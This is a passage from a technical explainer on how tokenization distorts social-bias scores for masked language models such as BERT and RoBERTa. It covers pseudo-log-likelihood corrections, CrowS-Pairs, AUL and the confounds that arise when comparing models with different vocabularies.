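Both fractions contain the same two trait words, so any advantage a word gets from being common or having an easily guessed ending cancels, provided the advantage is equally large for both groups. The average of $f$ was still positive for gender, race and professions, so RoBERTa seems to have these biases. But $f$ agreed with the original StereoSet score on the direction of the bias in only 54% to 62% of the English samples.

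### How the other pieces give a split name away

PLL was meant to make the number of tokens unimportant, but Kauf and Ivanova found that it gives split words scores that are far too high. "Souvenir" may be a surprising word in a sentence, but "so" is easy to guess when "##uven" and "##ir" are visible. Each of the other pieces is easy to guess in the same way, so PLL never measures how surprising the whole word is.

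Their correction masks the current piece and all later pieces of the same word. This is the left-to-right filling of the previous section, applied to each word $w$ in turn with the rest of the sentence visible:

$$\text{PLL}_{l2r}(S) = \sum_{w} \log P_{l2r}(w)$$

We can apply both scores to the invented probabilities for "Lakisha" from the previous section. With left-to-right filling, its three pieces had probabilities of 0.006, 0.05 and 0.90. Suppose these become 0.70, 0.95 and 0.90 when each piece is predicted with the other two visible. "Emily" is one token, so its probability is 0.008 under either method. Suppose also that "programmer" is half as likely after "Lakisha" as after "Emily".

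| Log probability | "Emily" | "Lakisha" |
|---|---|---|
| Name, plain PLL | −4.83 | −0.51 |
| Name, corrected | −4.83 | −8.22 |
| "is a programmer" | −6.54 | −7.23 |
| Whole sentence, plain PLL | −11.37 | −7.74 |
| Whole sentence, corrected | −11.37 | −15.45 |

Plain PLL makes "Lakisha" look 75 times as likely as "Emily", so the sentence about Lakisha scores higher even though the model associates programming with Emily. The corrected score reverses the order, but mainly because Lakisha is the less common name. The name accounts for 3.39 of the 4.08 gap, and "programmer" for only 0.69. The correction removes an error that favours split names, but the score now mostly reflects a true difference in name frequency, which is not a stereotype either. CrowS-Pairs scores only the words the two sentences share, which gives a gap of 0.69 here.

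The correction also applies only within a single word. "African American" is two words, so the model still predicts "African" with "American" visible. To score a label like this, a tester would have to treat the whole phrase as one word when masking.

### Evidence for the correction

Kauf and Ivanova first tested the scores on 782 pairs of simple sentences, such as "The traveler lost the souvenir". BERT's tokenizer split 19.6% of the words. Longer sentences should be less probable on average, but with plain PLL, sentences with more tokens tended to score higher. The correction restored the expected pattern. It also brought the scores of single words much closer to their frequency, and BERT's sentence scores closer to those of GPT-2. In two larger collections of text, where BERT splits only 8% of words, the differences were in the same direction but smaller.

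They also used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the grammatical sentence higher. For the last column, the model filled in each word independently.

| Model | Plain PLL | Corrected | Whole word masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.1 |
| BERT, large | 84.8 | 85.0 | 82.6 |
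| RoBERTa, base | 85.4 | 86.7 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa, large | 86.5 | 87.5 | 85.9 |

The corrected score is the best for all four models, though only by 0.2 to 1.3 points. RoBERTa gains more than BERT, which fits the explanation, because its tokenizer splits about a quarter of the words in ordinary text by the paper's count. On sentences with quantifiers, however, the correction lowered the smaller BERT's result from 71.2% to 69.8%. The inflation is probably milder in grammar tests than in a race test that compares mostly whole names with mostly split ones, where it would nearly always favour the same group.

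### Does CrowS-Pairs escape the inflation?

CrowS-Pairs never predicts the differing names, so it can't inflate their scores. The tokenizer may split a shared word, but it does so the same way in both sentences. *Unmasking the Mask* confirms that both sentences in a pair have the same number of tokens to predict. This avoids the error in the table above, where one sentence gained 4.32 from its name alone.

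But the inflation can hide a bias. Suppose that the tokenizer splits a trait into two pieces, and that changing the group halves the odds of the first piece. With the second piece visible, the first is almost certain for either group, so its probability drops only from 0.98 to 0.96, which lowers its logarithm by 0.02. For a rare trait stored as one token, halving the odds would lower the logarithm by about 0.69. The split trait therefore adds little to the difference between the sentences' scores, and small changes in the probabilities of "the", "are" or a full stop can determine which sentence scores higher.

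Pikuliak and colleagues found that such unrelated words do add noise. They adapted the StereoSet gender sentences to the CrowS-Pairs method and compared the results for stereotypical and opposite traits, which should differ if the model responds to the stereotype. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.52 when the score included all the shared words and 0.14 when it included only the trait. They didn't separate traits the tokenizer keeps whole from those it splits, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the noise comes from the tokenizer.

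Applying the correction to the shared words would give split traits their proper weight. Judging by the BLiMP results, the overall percentage might not change much. With 1,508 pairs, a score of about 60 has a standard error of 1.3 points, as large as the biggest gain in the BLiMP table. Scores for individual pairs with split traits could change much more.

### All Unmasked Likelihood

*Unmasking the Mask* proposes a score that uses no masks at all. All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL) gives the model the complete sentence and averages the log probabilities of the tokens that are already there:

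$$\text{AUL}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(s_t \mid S)$$

Scoring a whole sentence without masking any words takes only one model run. Proponents argue that masking removes information the model would normally have and makes the result depend on which words the tester hides.

One objection to unmasked input is that the model can copy the answer from it. Liu and Hou (2023), in *Constructing Holistic Measures for Social Biases in Masked Language Models*, call this evidence leakage, although they use unmasked input for their own measures. *Unmasking the Mask* argues that the model can't simply copy, because it compresses the sentence before making its predictions. The paper tested this by shuffling the words of each sentence and recording how many tokens the models still recovered. The table gives percentages for CrowS-Pairs.

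| Model | Shared tokens, masked | All tokens, visible | All tokens, visible and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.0 | 82.8 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 68.1 | 99.5 | 80.8 |
| ALBERT | 56.2 | 88.0 | 80.9 |

Shuffling a sentence lowers accuracy, so context matters. But all three models recover more tokens from a shuffled sentence with the answers visible than from an intact sentence with the answers hidden, which is hard to explain unless they do a lot of copying.

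BERT's training suggests what is left after the copying. When BERT had to predict a visible token, that token was as likely to be a random replacement as the original, so BERT learned to judge whether a visible token belongs there. If the other words give a token a probability of $p$, an ideal model with 30,000 vocabulary entries would consider it the original with a probability of about

$$\frac{p}{p + 1/30{,}000}$$

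This is 0.99996 for $p$ = 0.9 and 0.97 for $p$ = 0.001, so the difference in log probability shrinks from 6.8 to 0.03. AUL can therefore still detect a word that looks out of place, but it barely distinguishes likely words from fairly unlikely ones.

When a name is split, its pieces are visible and predict one another, so each adds almost nothing to the AUL sum but still counts in the number of tokens $n$. In the example with "programmer", where the word's probability is about 0.002 for Emily and 0.001 for Lakisha, the formula gives a sum of −0.021 for Emily's sentence and −0.033 for Lakisha's. Dividing by four tokens for Emily and six for Lakisha gives −0.0052 and −0.0055. The two extra pieces nearly erase the difference, and with another one or two, Lakisha's sentence would score higher.

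On CrowS-Pairs, replacing the dataset's original measure with AUL lowers BERT's bias score from 58.6 to 52.9 and ALBERT's from 60.4 to 53.3. *Unmasking the Mask* concludes that earlier measures overestimate bias, and reports that AUL agrees better with human judgments of which pairs express a bias. But masking is not the only difference between the two measures, because AUL also scores the words that differ within a pair, which the CrowS-Pairs measure deliberately leaves out. Part of the reduction could therefore come from those words, such as names, and the number of tokens they are split into.

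### Few bias tests use the correction

*AmchiBias* is one of the few bias tests that use the corrected score. Its 313 sentence pairs mention groups in Goa, such as the Tarvottis (seafarers) and Mundkars (tenants), whose names most tokenizers are likely to split. It doesn't report plain PLL for comparison, so readers can't tell how much the correction changed. It also scores every word, including the group names, so a difference in how common two names are can decide a pair, as it did for "Emily" and "Lakisha".

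In English, the models that split the group names into more pieces had lower bias scores, with a correlation of −0.82. This is based on only five models, and a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time. In Konkani, the correlation was positive, at 0.43. A sentence score can include a name of any length, but only if the tokenizer preserves the name. The tokenizer of one of the models, IndicBERT-v1, drops vowel signs in Konkani, so the name "Nustekar" loses three of its five syllables.

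Other recent work still uses the original CrowS-Pairs formula. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) applies it to Dutch, French and English models, and the package by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues offers it along with AUL. Recomputing the English CrowS-Pairs results with corrected scores would require little more than changing the masking, but no one seems to have published such results.

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) rescored CrowS-Pairs using the differing words instead of the shared ones, which makes the inflation worse. When several tokens differ, the method masks each one individually and averages their probabilities. For the invented numbers above, that gives 0.85 for "Lakisha" and 0.008 for "Emily", so the sentence about Lakisha would score higher regardless of its content. In 1,290 of the 1,508 pairs, the sentence about the disadvantaged group is the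 more stereotyping one. If tokenizers split that group's names more often, this method would overstate the bias.

### Comparison with a reading task

Even without these faults, a sentence score would measure only the probabilities a model assigns to words. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether such scores predict bias in a task closer to real use. They started from WinoQueer, a set of 46,036 sentence pairs with stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people had reported in a survey. The original test scores the words that both sentences in a pair share, as CrowS-Pairs does. For their version, they trained the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, a model might be given "James is queer" and then "James is a danger to children". The first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so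 the right answer is always "neutral". A model counts as biased if it rates the stereotype as more likely to follow from "James is queer" than from "James is heterosexual".

They compared the two kinds of score for six BERT and RoBERTa models, each in its original form and after two kinds of further training meant to reduce bias. They tried eight ways of turning the judgments into a percentage. With the best of these, the word-based score explained 33% of the variation in the other score ($R^2$ = 0.328). For the simplest, which just compares the two probabilities that the stereotype follows, the published figures give an $R^2$ of about 0.08.

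The two measures can even give opposite results on whether a model has improved. After further training on news about LGBTQ+ people, the larger cased BERT's word-based score fell from 70.7 to 58.5, closer to the ideal of 50, but its score on the reading task rose from 63.2 to 79.5.

This doesn't establish that the word-based scores are at fault. The eight versions of the reading score also agreed poorly with each other, with only five of the 28 pairs having an $R^2$ above 0.5. The models needed extra training for the task, which may have changed their biases. Felkner and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test, along with tests of the finished application.

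They also found that the word-based score was particularly sensitive to the term for the comparison group, such as "straight", "heterosexual" or "cisgender". The term "cis" produced many of the most extreme differences in several models, and they suggested this was because the word was rare in the training text. They did not check how the tokenizers split these terms. Differences in splitting could be another reason why near-synonyms give different results.

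## Comparing models whose vocabularies differ

A claim such as "RoBERTa is more biased than BERT" is based on two test scores. If the models have different vocabularies, the scores can differ even when the models have learned the same associations. A test limited to single-token words may use different words for each model. A test that allows split words can use the same list for both, but a name may be one token in one model and three in the other, which can change the name's score.

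### Different words give different averages

Suppose models A and B have learned the same associations between five names and a trait, but A's vocabulary contains all five names and B's contains only three.

| | Association in both models | Scored in A | Scored in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name 1 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Name 2 | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Name 3 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Name 4 | 0.1 | yes | no |
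| Name 5 | −0.2 | yes | no |
| Mean of the scored names | | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Model B looks 75% more biased than model A, and the whole difference comes from the two names it can't predict.

The word list also affects effect sizes, because it determines both the difference between the groups and the standard deviation. Suppose a comparison group of five names has the same associations with opposite signs, and B's vocabulary again contains only the first three. Model A's effect size is then 0.80/0.57 = 1.41, and model B's is 1.40/0.72 = 1.95, just below the maximum of 2. With only one name in each group, the effect size is 2 or −2 whatever the associations are.

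For very short lists, Bao therefore divides by a constant, 1.414, instead of the standard deviation of the words. This constant is the standard deviation of the difference between the logarithms of two random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A language model's probabilities may not vary by that amount, but a constant keeps the denominator from changing with the list. In the example, the effect sizes would be 0.57 and 0.99. The averages still differ because of the missing names.

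Missing names can also make a model look less biased. Based on Wolfe and Caliskan's results, a model with associations like BERT's but fewer of the rare names in its vocabulary would tend to look less racially biased and more gender-biased than BERT.

The LPBS results from Husse and Spitz, all for uncased BERT, show how large such differences can be. Switching from the simplified to the reduced word lists roughly halved the race score and nearly doubled the career score. If the two sets of scores had come from different models, the first model would seem to have about twice the racial bias and half the gender bias of the second.

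### How much vocabularies differ

Bao's study of 12 models lists vocabulary sizes for BERT, RoBERTa and several related models, including BERTweet, which was trained on Twitter posts. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, a more recent masked model, and Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) extended its design to more than 1,800 languages in *mmBERT*. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) and *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) describe versions for Polish and Icelandic.

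| Model | Vocabulary entries |
|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 28,996 |
| ALBERT | 30,000 |
| BERT, uncased | 30,522 |
| Icelandic ModernBERT | 32,768 |
| Polish ModernBERT, base | 50,008 |
| RoBERTa | 50,265 |
| BERTweet, large | 50,265 |
| ModernBERT | 50,368 |
| BERTweet, base | 64,001 |
| Polish ModernBERT, large | 128,256 |
| mmBERT | 256,000 |

The two sizes of BERTweet have different vocabularies, and so do the two sizes of Polish ModernBERT. The Polish developers used the bigger vocabulary only for the large model, where its extra parameters make up a smaller share of the total. Anyone who compares the base and large versions of either model to see whether bias grows with size is also changing the vocabulary.

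Models that share a tokenizer avoid this problem because their vocabularies hold the same words. Most recent masked models reuse BERT's original tokenizer, according to *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*. The Polish models come in short-context and long-context versions, and the two versions share a tokenizer at each size.

A vocabulary's size is a poor guide to which stimuli it contains. mmBERT has more than eight times as many entries as BERT, but they cover many languages. An and Rudinger found fewer single-token names of Black, Asian and Hispanic women in RoBERTa's larger vocabulary than in BERT's, though this may partly reflect how they looked the names up.

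Average token counts don't help much either. The Icelandic tokenizer averages 1.54 tokens per word on ordinary text, while an older Icelandic model with about 50,000 entries averages 1.51. The roughly 17,000 extra entries reduce the token count by only 2%. Most words in ordinary text are common, and both tokenizers are likely to keep them whole. The extra entries are mainly rarer strings, which may include many of the names in a bias test.

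The figure that matters is coverage, measured separately for each group. If $G$ is a group's word list and $V_m$ is the vocabulary of model $m$,

$$\text{coverage}_m(G) = \frac{|\{w \in G : w \in V_m\}|}{|G|}$$

where each word must have the capital letters and space marker that the slot requires. For WEAT's race test, the only published count seems to be the one by Kurita and colleagues for African American names in BERT's vocabulary. Checking all 64 names against every English tokenizer in the table would take a few minutes.

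### Using only the words that both models hold

A common remedy is to test both models on the words that appear in both vocabularies. In the five-name example, both would then score 0.70. The comparison is fair, since neither model gets an easier list, but 0.70 overstates the average association for all five names. The shared list also tends to consist of the most frequent words, because a word is dropped if either vocabulary lacks it.

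Adding models to a comparison can make the shared list of names less balanced. In Nayeem and Rafiei's count, a white man's name was 5.4 times as likely as a Black woman's to be a single token in at least one of 12 tokenizers, and about 11 times as likely to be a single token in all 12. A shared list also can't be longer than the list for the vocabulary with the fewest names.

Nayeem and Rafiei used a shared list to compare how 17 generative models arrange the vectors of first names. The list had 7,460 names, more than the 4,052 shared by all 12 tokenizers, because the comparison excluded the closed models and DeepSeek, whose vocabulary had the fewest names. A shared list worked well here because the goal was to compare the models' vectors for the same whole names. Models from the same family arranged the names more similarly than models from different families, with average similarities of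 0.694 and 0.544 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result applies only to names that all these tokenizers keep whole.

A shared list can also change the order of two models when a third joins the comparison. Suppose the associations are as follows:

| | Name 1 | Name 2 | Name 3 | Name 4 | Mean of all four | Mean of names 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
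| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With all four names, model B is more biased. If researchers add a model whose vocabulary contains only names 1 and 2, the shared list shrinks to those two and model A becomes more biased. A published ranking based on a shared list therefore applies only to the models in that study, and adding a new model requires recomputing the old scores.

Testers can avoid the problem by choosing mask words that every vocabulary contains. Bao did this in a study of 50 occupations, comparing "man" and "woman" in sentences such as "The ____ works as a nurse". Across the 12 models, the correlation between the results and the actual share of men in each occupation ranged from 0.52 for the smaller cased BERT to 0.80 for the smaller RoBERTa.

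Even when every model was given the same mask words, the ranking depended on the sentence. With "The ____ works as a nurse", uncased DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT, had a higher correlation (0.70) than BERT (0.61). With "____ occupation is nurse" and the options "His" and "Her", BERT had the higher correlation (0.66 compared with 0.56). The two models have vocabularies of the same size, so the change in ranking can't come from missing words. These correlations measure how well a model reflects the labour market rather than how biased it is, but a ranking by bias could be just as sensitive to the sentence.

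### What one vocabulary entry is worth

A name may be a single token in one model and several tokens in another. To judge how much this matters, we need to know how splitting a word would change its probability. Lesci and colleagues estimated this for left-to-right models.

Whole words are more frequent than split ones, so a difference in their probabilities could come from frequency rather than from how they are tokenized. Splitting a whole word into pieces doesn't help either, since the model wasn't trained on the word in that form. Lesci and colleagues instead used a regression-discontinuity design, a method from economics for studying rules with an arbitrary cutoff. For example, researchers can use it to compare students who just passed an exam with students who just failed.

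Here, the cutoff is the vocabulary limit. Lesci and colleagues let the tokenizer's algorithm continue past 32,000 entries and recorded which strings it would have added next. This gave every string a rank $k$. They then trained a model with the first 32,000 entries and measured $Y$, the average log probability it gave a string's characters across the contexts where they occurred. For a split string, this meant multiplying the probabilities of its pieces. Using about 5,000 strings around the cutoff, they fitted

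$$E[Y \mid k] = f(k) + \psi W_k$$

where $f$ is a straight line, $W_k$ is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest, and $\psi$ is the size of the jump at the cutoff. Strings just above and just below the limit should be alike in other ways, so the jump measures the effect of having an entry.

In a model with 57 million parameters, not counting its word vectors, the log probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for strings just outside it. This difference of 2.88 nats (natural-log units) makes a string with its own entry about 17 times as likely. With WordPiece, the type of tokenizer BERT uses, the effect was 2.51 nats, or about 12-fold. The effect was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000 and similar with 32,000 and 128,000. The 2.7-fold effect mentioned earlier, for 850 million parameters, is about 1 nat, nearly the same as with 340 million.

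Lesci and colleagues prove that the effect would be zero in a perfect model, because the probability of a text doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits it. But after an early drop in training, the effect grew, even though the models were improving.

In the earlier LPBS example, revealing "programmer" doubled the odds of "he" against "she", a change of 0.69 nats. An effect of 2.88 nats is about four times as large. If a bias test compared the raw probabilities of a whole name and a split one, the effect of the split could easily outweigh the association the test is meant to measure.

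All of these models generate text from left to right, so applying the result to BERT is an inference. BERT's smaller version, with about 110 million parameters, is between the studied models in size. In a masked model, the size and even the direction of the effect may depend on the scoring method, because extra masks can reveal a name's length and plain pseudo-log-likelihood inflates the scores of split words.

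The estimate also averages over strings near the cutoff, many of which are word pieces rather than names. A name split into four pieces might have a larger penalty than one split into two.

### When the prior removes the penalty

LPBS compares a name's probability with the same name's prior, so it can remove a penalty for splitting if the penalty is constant. Let $\ell(w,c)$ be the log probability that a model would give name $w$ in context $c$ if the name were whole, and let $\delta(w,c)$ be the amount it loses because the tokenizer splits it. The measured association with attribute $a$ is then

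$$\text{asc}_{split} = [\ell(w,a) - \delta(w,a)] - [\ell(w,\text{hidden}) - \delta(w,\text{hidden})]$$

$$= \text{asc}_{whole} - [\delta(w,a) - \delta(w,\text{hidden})]$$

If the penalty is the same in both sentences, the last bracket is zero. If it changes with the context, the difference stays in the score. This example uses invented log probabilities for one name:

| | Attribute hidden | Attribute visible | Association |
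|---|---|---|---|
| Whole name | −9.0 | −9.6 | −0.6 |
| Split, penalty of 2.0 in both | −11.0 | −11.6 | −0.6 |
| Split, penalty of 2.0 hidden and 2.5 visible | −11.0 | −12.1 | −1.1 |
| Split, penalty of 2.0 hidden and 1.5 visible | −11.0 | −11.1 | −0.1 |

A model that splits the name could therefore appear to have almost twice the association of a model that keeps it whole, or it could appear to have hardly any.

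Lesci and colleagues found evidence that the penalty varies. The log probabilities of strings outside the vocabulary varied much more across contexts than those of strings inside it. A constant penalty would lower all of a string's log probabilities by the same amount and leave their spread unchanged.

This doesn't mean that the penalty varies with the trait. If all attributes have the same prior, the hidden term cancels when we compare attribute sets $A$ and $B$, and the error that splitting adds is

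$$-\left[\operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \delta(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \delta(w,b)\right]$$

Random variation in the penalty mostly averages out over 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. An error remains if the penalty is consistently larger with one set, for example because the pleasant words make the first piece of the name harder to predict.

Random variation still reduces the effect size, because it increases the standard deviation in the denominator. Suppose the difference between the attribute sets is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the effect size is 1.0. If splitting adds random variation of the same size, the standard deviation rises to 0.71 and the effect size falls to 0.71. A model that splits more names could therefore look less biased than a model that has the same associations but splits fewer.

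### A comparison of 39 models

*A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance* (Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala, 2023) examined which properties of a masked model predict its bias score. It tested 39 models on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet with a variant of All Unmasked Likelihood that gives more weight to tokens that receive more attention in the model. Every model could score every sentence, so the comparison avoids the selection problem but still has the problem of scale.

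They described each model by 30 properties, including its size, training text and type of tokenizer. They then trained gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict the bias scores from these properties, and calculated how much each one contributed. The type of tokenizer contributed the most for StereoSet (0.356) and the second most for CrowS-Pairs (0.191), after the number of parameters (0.297). Vocabulary size contributed almost nothing (0.000 and 0.005).

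Vocabulary size may still matter. The table gives the average bias scores of the top five models in each group; a score of 50 counts as unbiased. SentencePiece is a tokenizer program that treats spaces as ordinary characters; ALBERT and many multilingual models use it.

| Group | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | 58.422 | 60.322 |
| WordPiece | 57.838 | 60.086 |
| SentencePiece | 54.800 | 56.382 |
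| Fewer than 50,000 entries | 58.196 | 60.674 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 entries | 58.422 | 60.322 |
| More than 100,000 entries | 52.386 | 53.602 |

The averages for BPE and for medium-sized vocabularies are identical to three decimal places, evidently because both groups contain the same models. The contributions come from general English models, among which only RoBERTa and its relatives use BPE or have vocabularies of more than 50,000 entries. Vocabulary size adds no information to the decision trees beyond the type of tokenizer.

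For the same reason, the large contribution of the tokenizer isn't clear evidence that tokenizers affect bias. RoBERTa and BERT also differ in their training text and training method, so the tokenizer type may only indicate which family a model belongs to. Similarly, the models with the largest vocabularies are all multilingual, so their low scores may not be due to vocabulary size. Zhou and colleagues write in their introduction that models with BPE have less bias, but in this table BPE has the highest average score of the three tokenizer types on both tests.

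The two tests also produce only moderately similar rankings of the models by bias (rank correlation 0.62). Even if two models shared a tokenizer, a ranking based on one set of sentences might not hold for another.

### Checks that would support a comparison

Five checks would help readers judge whether a difference between two models reflects more than their different vocabularies. Researchers have tried most of these checks in some form, but rarely to compare masked language models.

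| Check | Closest published example |
|---|---|
| Coverage for each group and model | Nayeem and Rafiei, for 12 tokenizers of generative models |
| Results for shared and model-specific lists, side by side | Husse and Spitz, with three lists but only one masked model |
| Resampling of the words | apparently none; CEAT resamples sentences |
| Matched numbers of tokens | Nayeem and Rafiei, with matched name pairs within each model |
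| A reference model rerun on each reduced list | Kurita and colleagues, with GloVe, for BERT's list only |

Researchers should report coverage first, because it is the easiest check to report and shows which others a comparison needs. If both vocabularies contain the same 30 of 32 names, selection is hardly a concern. If one contains 30 and the other five, researchers should report each model's score on its own list and on the shared list. If the models' scores differ only on the separate lists, the difference in names probably explains the gap.

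Running a reference model on both word lists makes this more precise. In the five-name example, model A's vocabulary contains every name, so A can serve as the reference. On B's three names, A scores 0.70, the same as B, so the whole gap comes from the difference between the lists. In practice, the reference could be a set of word vectors such as GloVe. If its score changes between the two lists by about as much as the models' scores differ, there is little reason to call one model more biased. This check is only suggestive, because the missing words may have different associations in the reference than in the models.

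Resampling shows how much a result depends on particular words. Three of the five names can be chosen in ten ways, and model A's average ranges from 0.13 to 0.70 depending on the choice. The three names on model B's list give the highest average. For a shared list, a tester can draw names at random with replacement, compute the difference between the models' scores, and repeat this several thousand times. Each draw should be the same for both models, so that an unusual name affects both scores. If the difference changes sign in many of the draws, the list is too short to rank the models. Resampling can't show how the missing names would have changed the result.

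Matching on token counts addresses the problem of scale. The simplest version compares two models only on names that are whole in both or have the same number of pieces in both. But the other names are useful too, because they can reveal the effect of splitting. Let $\theta$ be the true difference between models A and B, and suppose splitting shifts a name's measured association by $\delta$ in either model. Then the average difference between the models' scores is

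$$D_{\text{whole only in A}} = \theta - \delta \qquad\qquad D_{\text{whole only in B}} = \theta + \delta$$

The mean of the two is $\theta$, and half the gap between them is $\delta$. If names that are whole only in A score 0.5 higher in A, and names that are whole only in B score 0.1 higher in A, the true difference is 0.3, and splitting lowers a score by 0.2. This method works only if the two sets of names are otherwise similar and splitting has the same effect in both models. It also fails if one vocabulary contains nearly all the names in the other, because one of the sets would be almost empty.

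The strongest check is to train one's own models on the same text, with the same design but different vocabularies. Zhou and colleagues call such controlled training ideal but expensive, though it no longer has to be expensive for small models. *Beyond IceBERT* reports that training a 136-million-parameter ModernBERT took 4.5 node-hours (4.5 hours on one multi-processor server), and a 12-million-parameter version took 0.1. A research group could train several models with each vocabulary, to allow for chance differences between training runs, and give them all the same stereotype test.

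No one seems to have published such an experiment for masked models. Its results might not apply directly to larger models, because Lesci and colleagues found that having a vocabulary entry matters more in small models. The Icelandic model was also trained on only about 11 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for the English ModernBERT. But if changing the vocabulary alone changed the bias score by as much as the differences between models in published comparisons, those comparisons would need to be redone.
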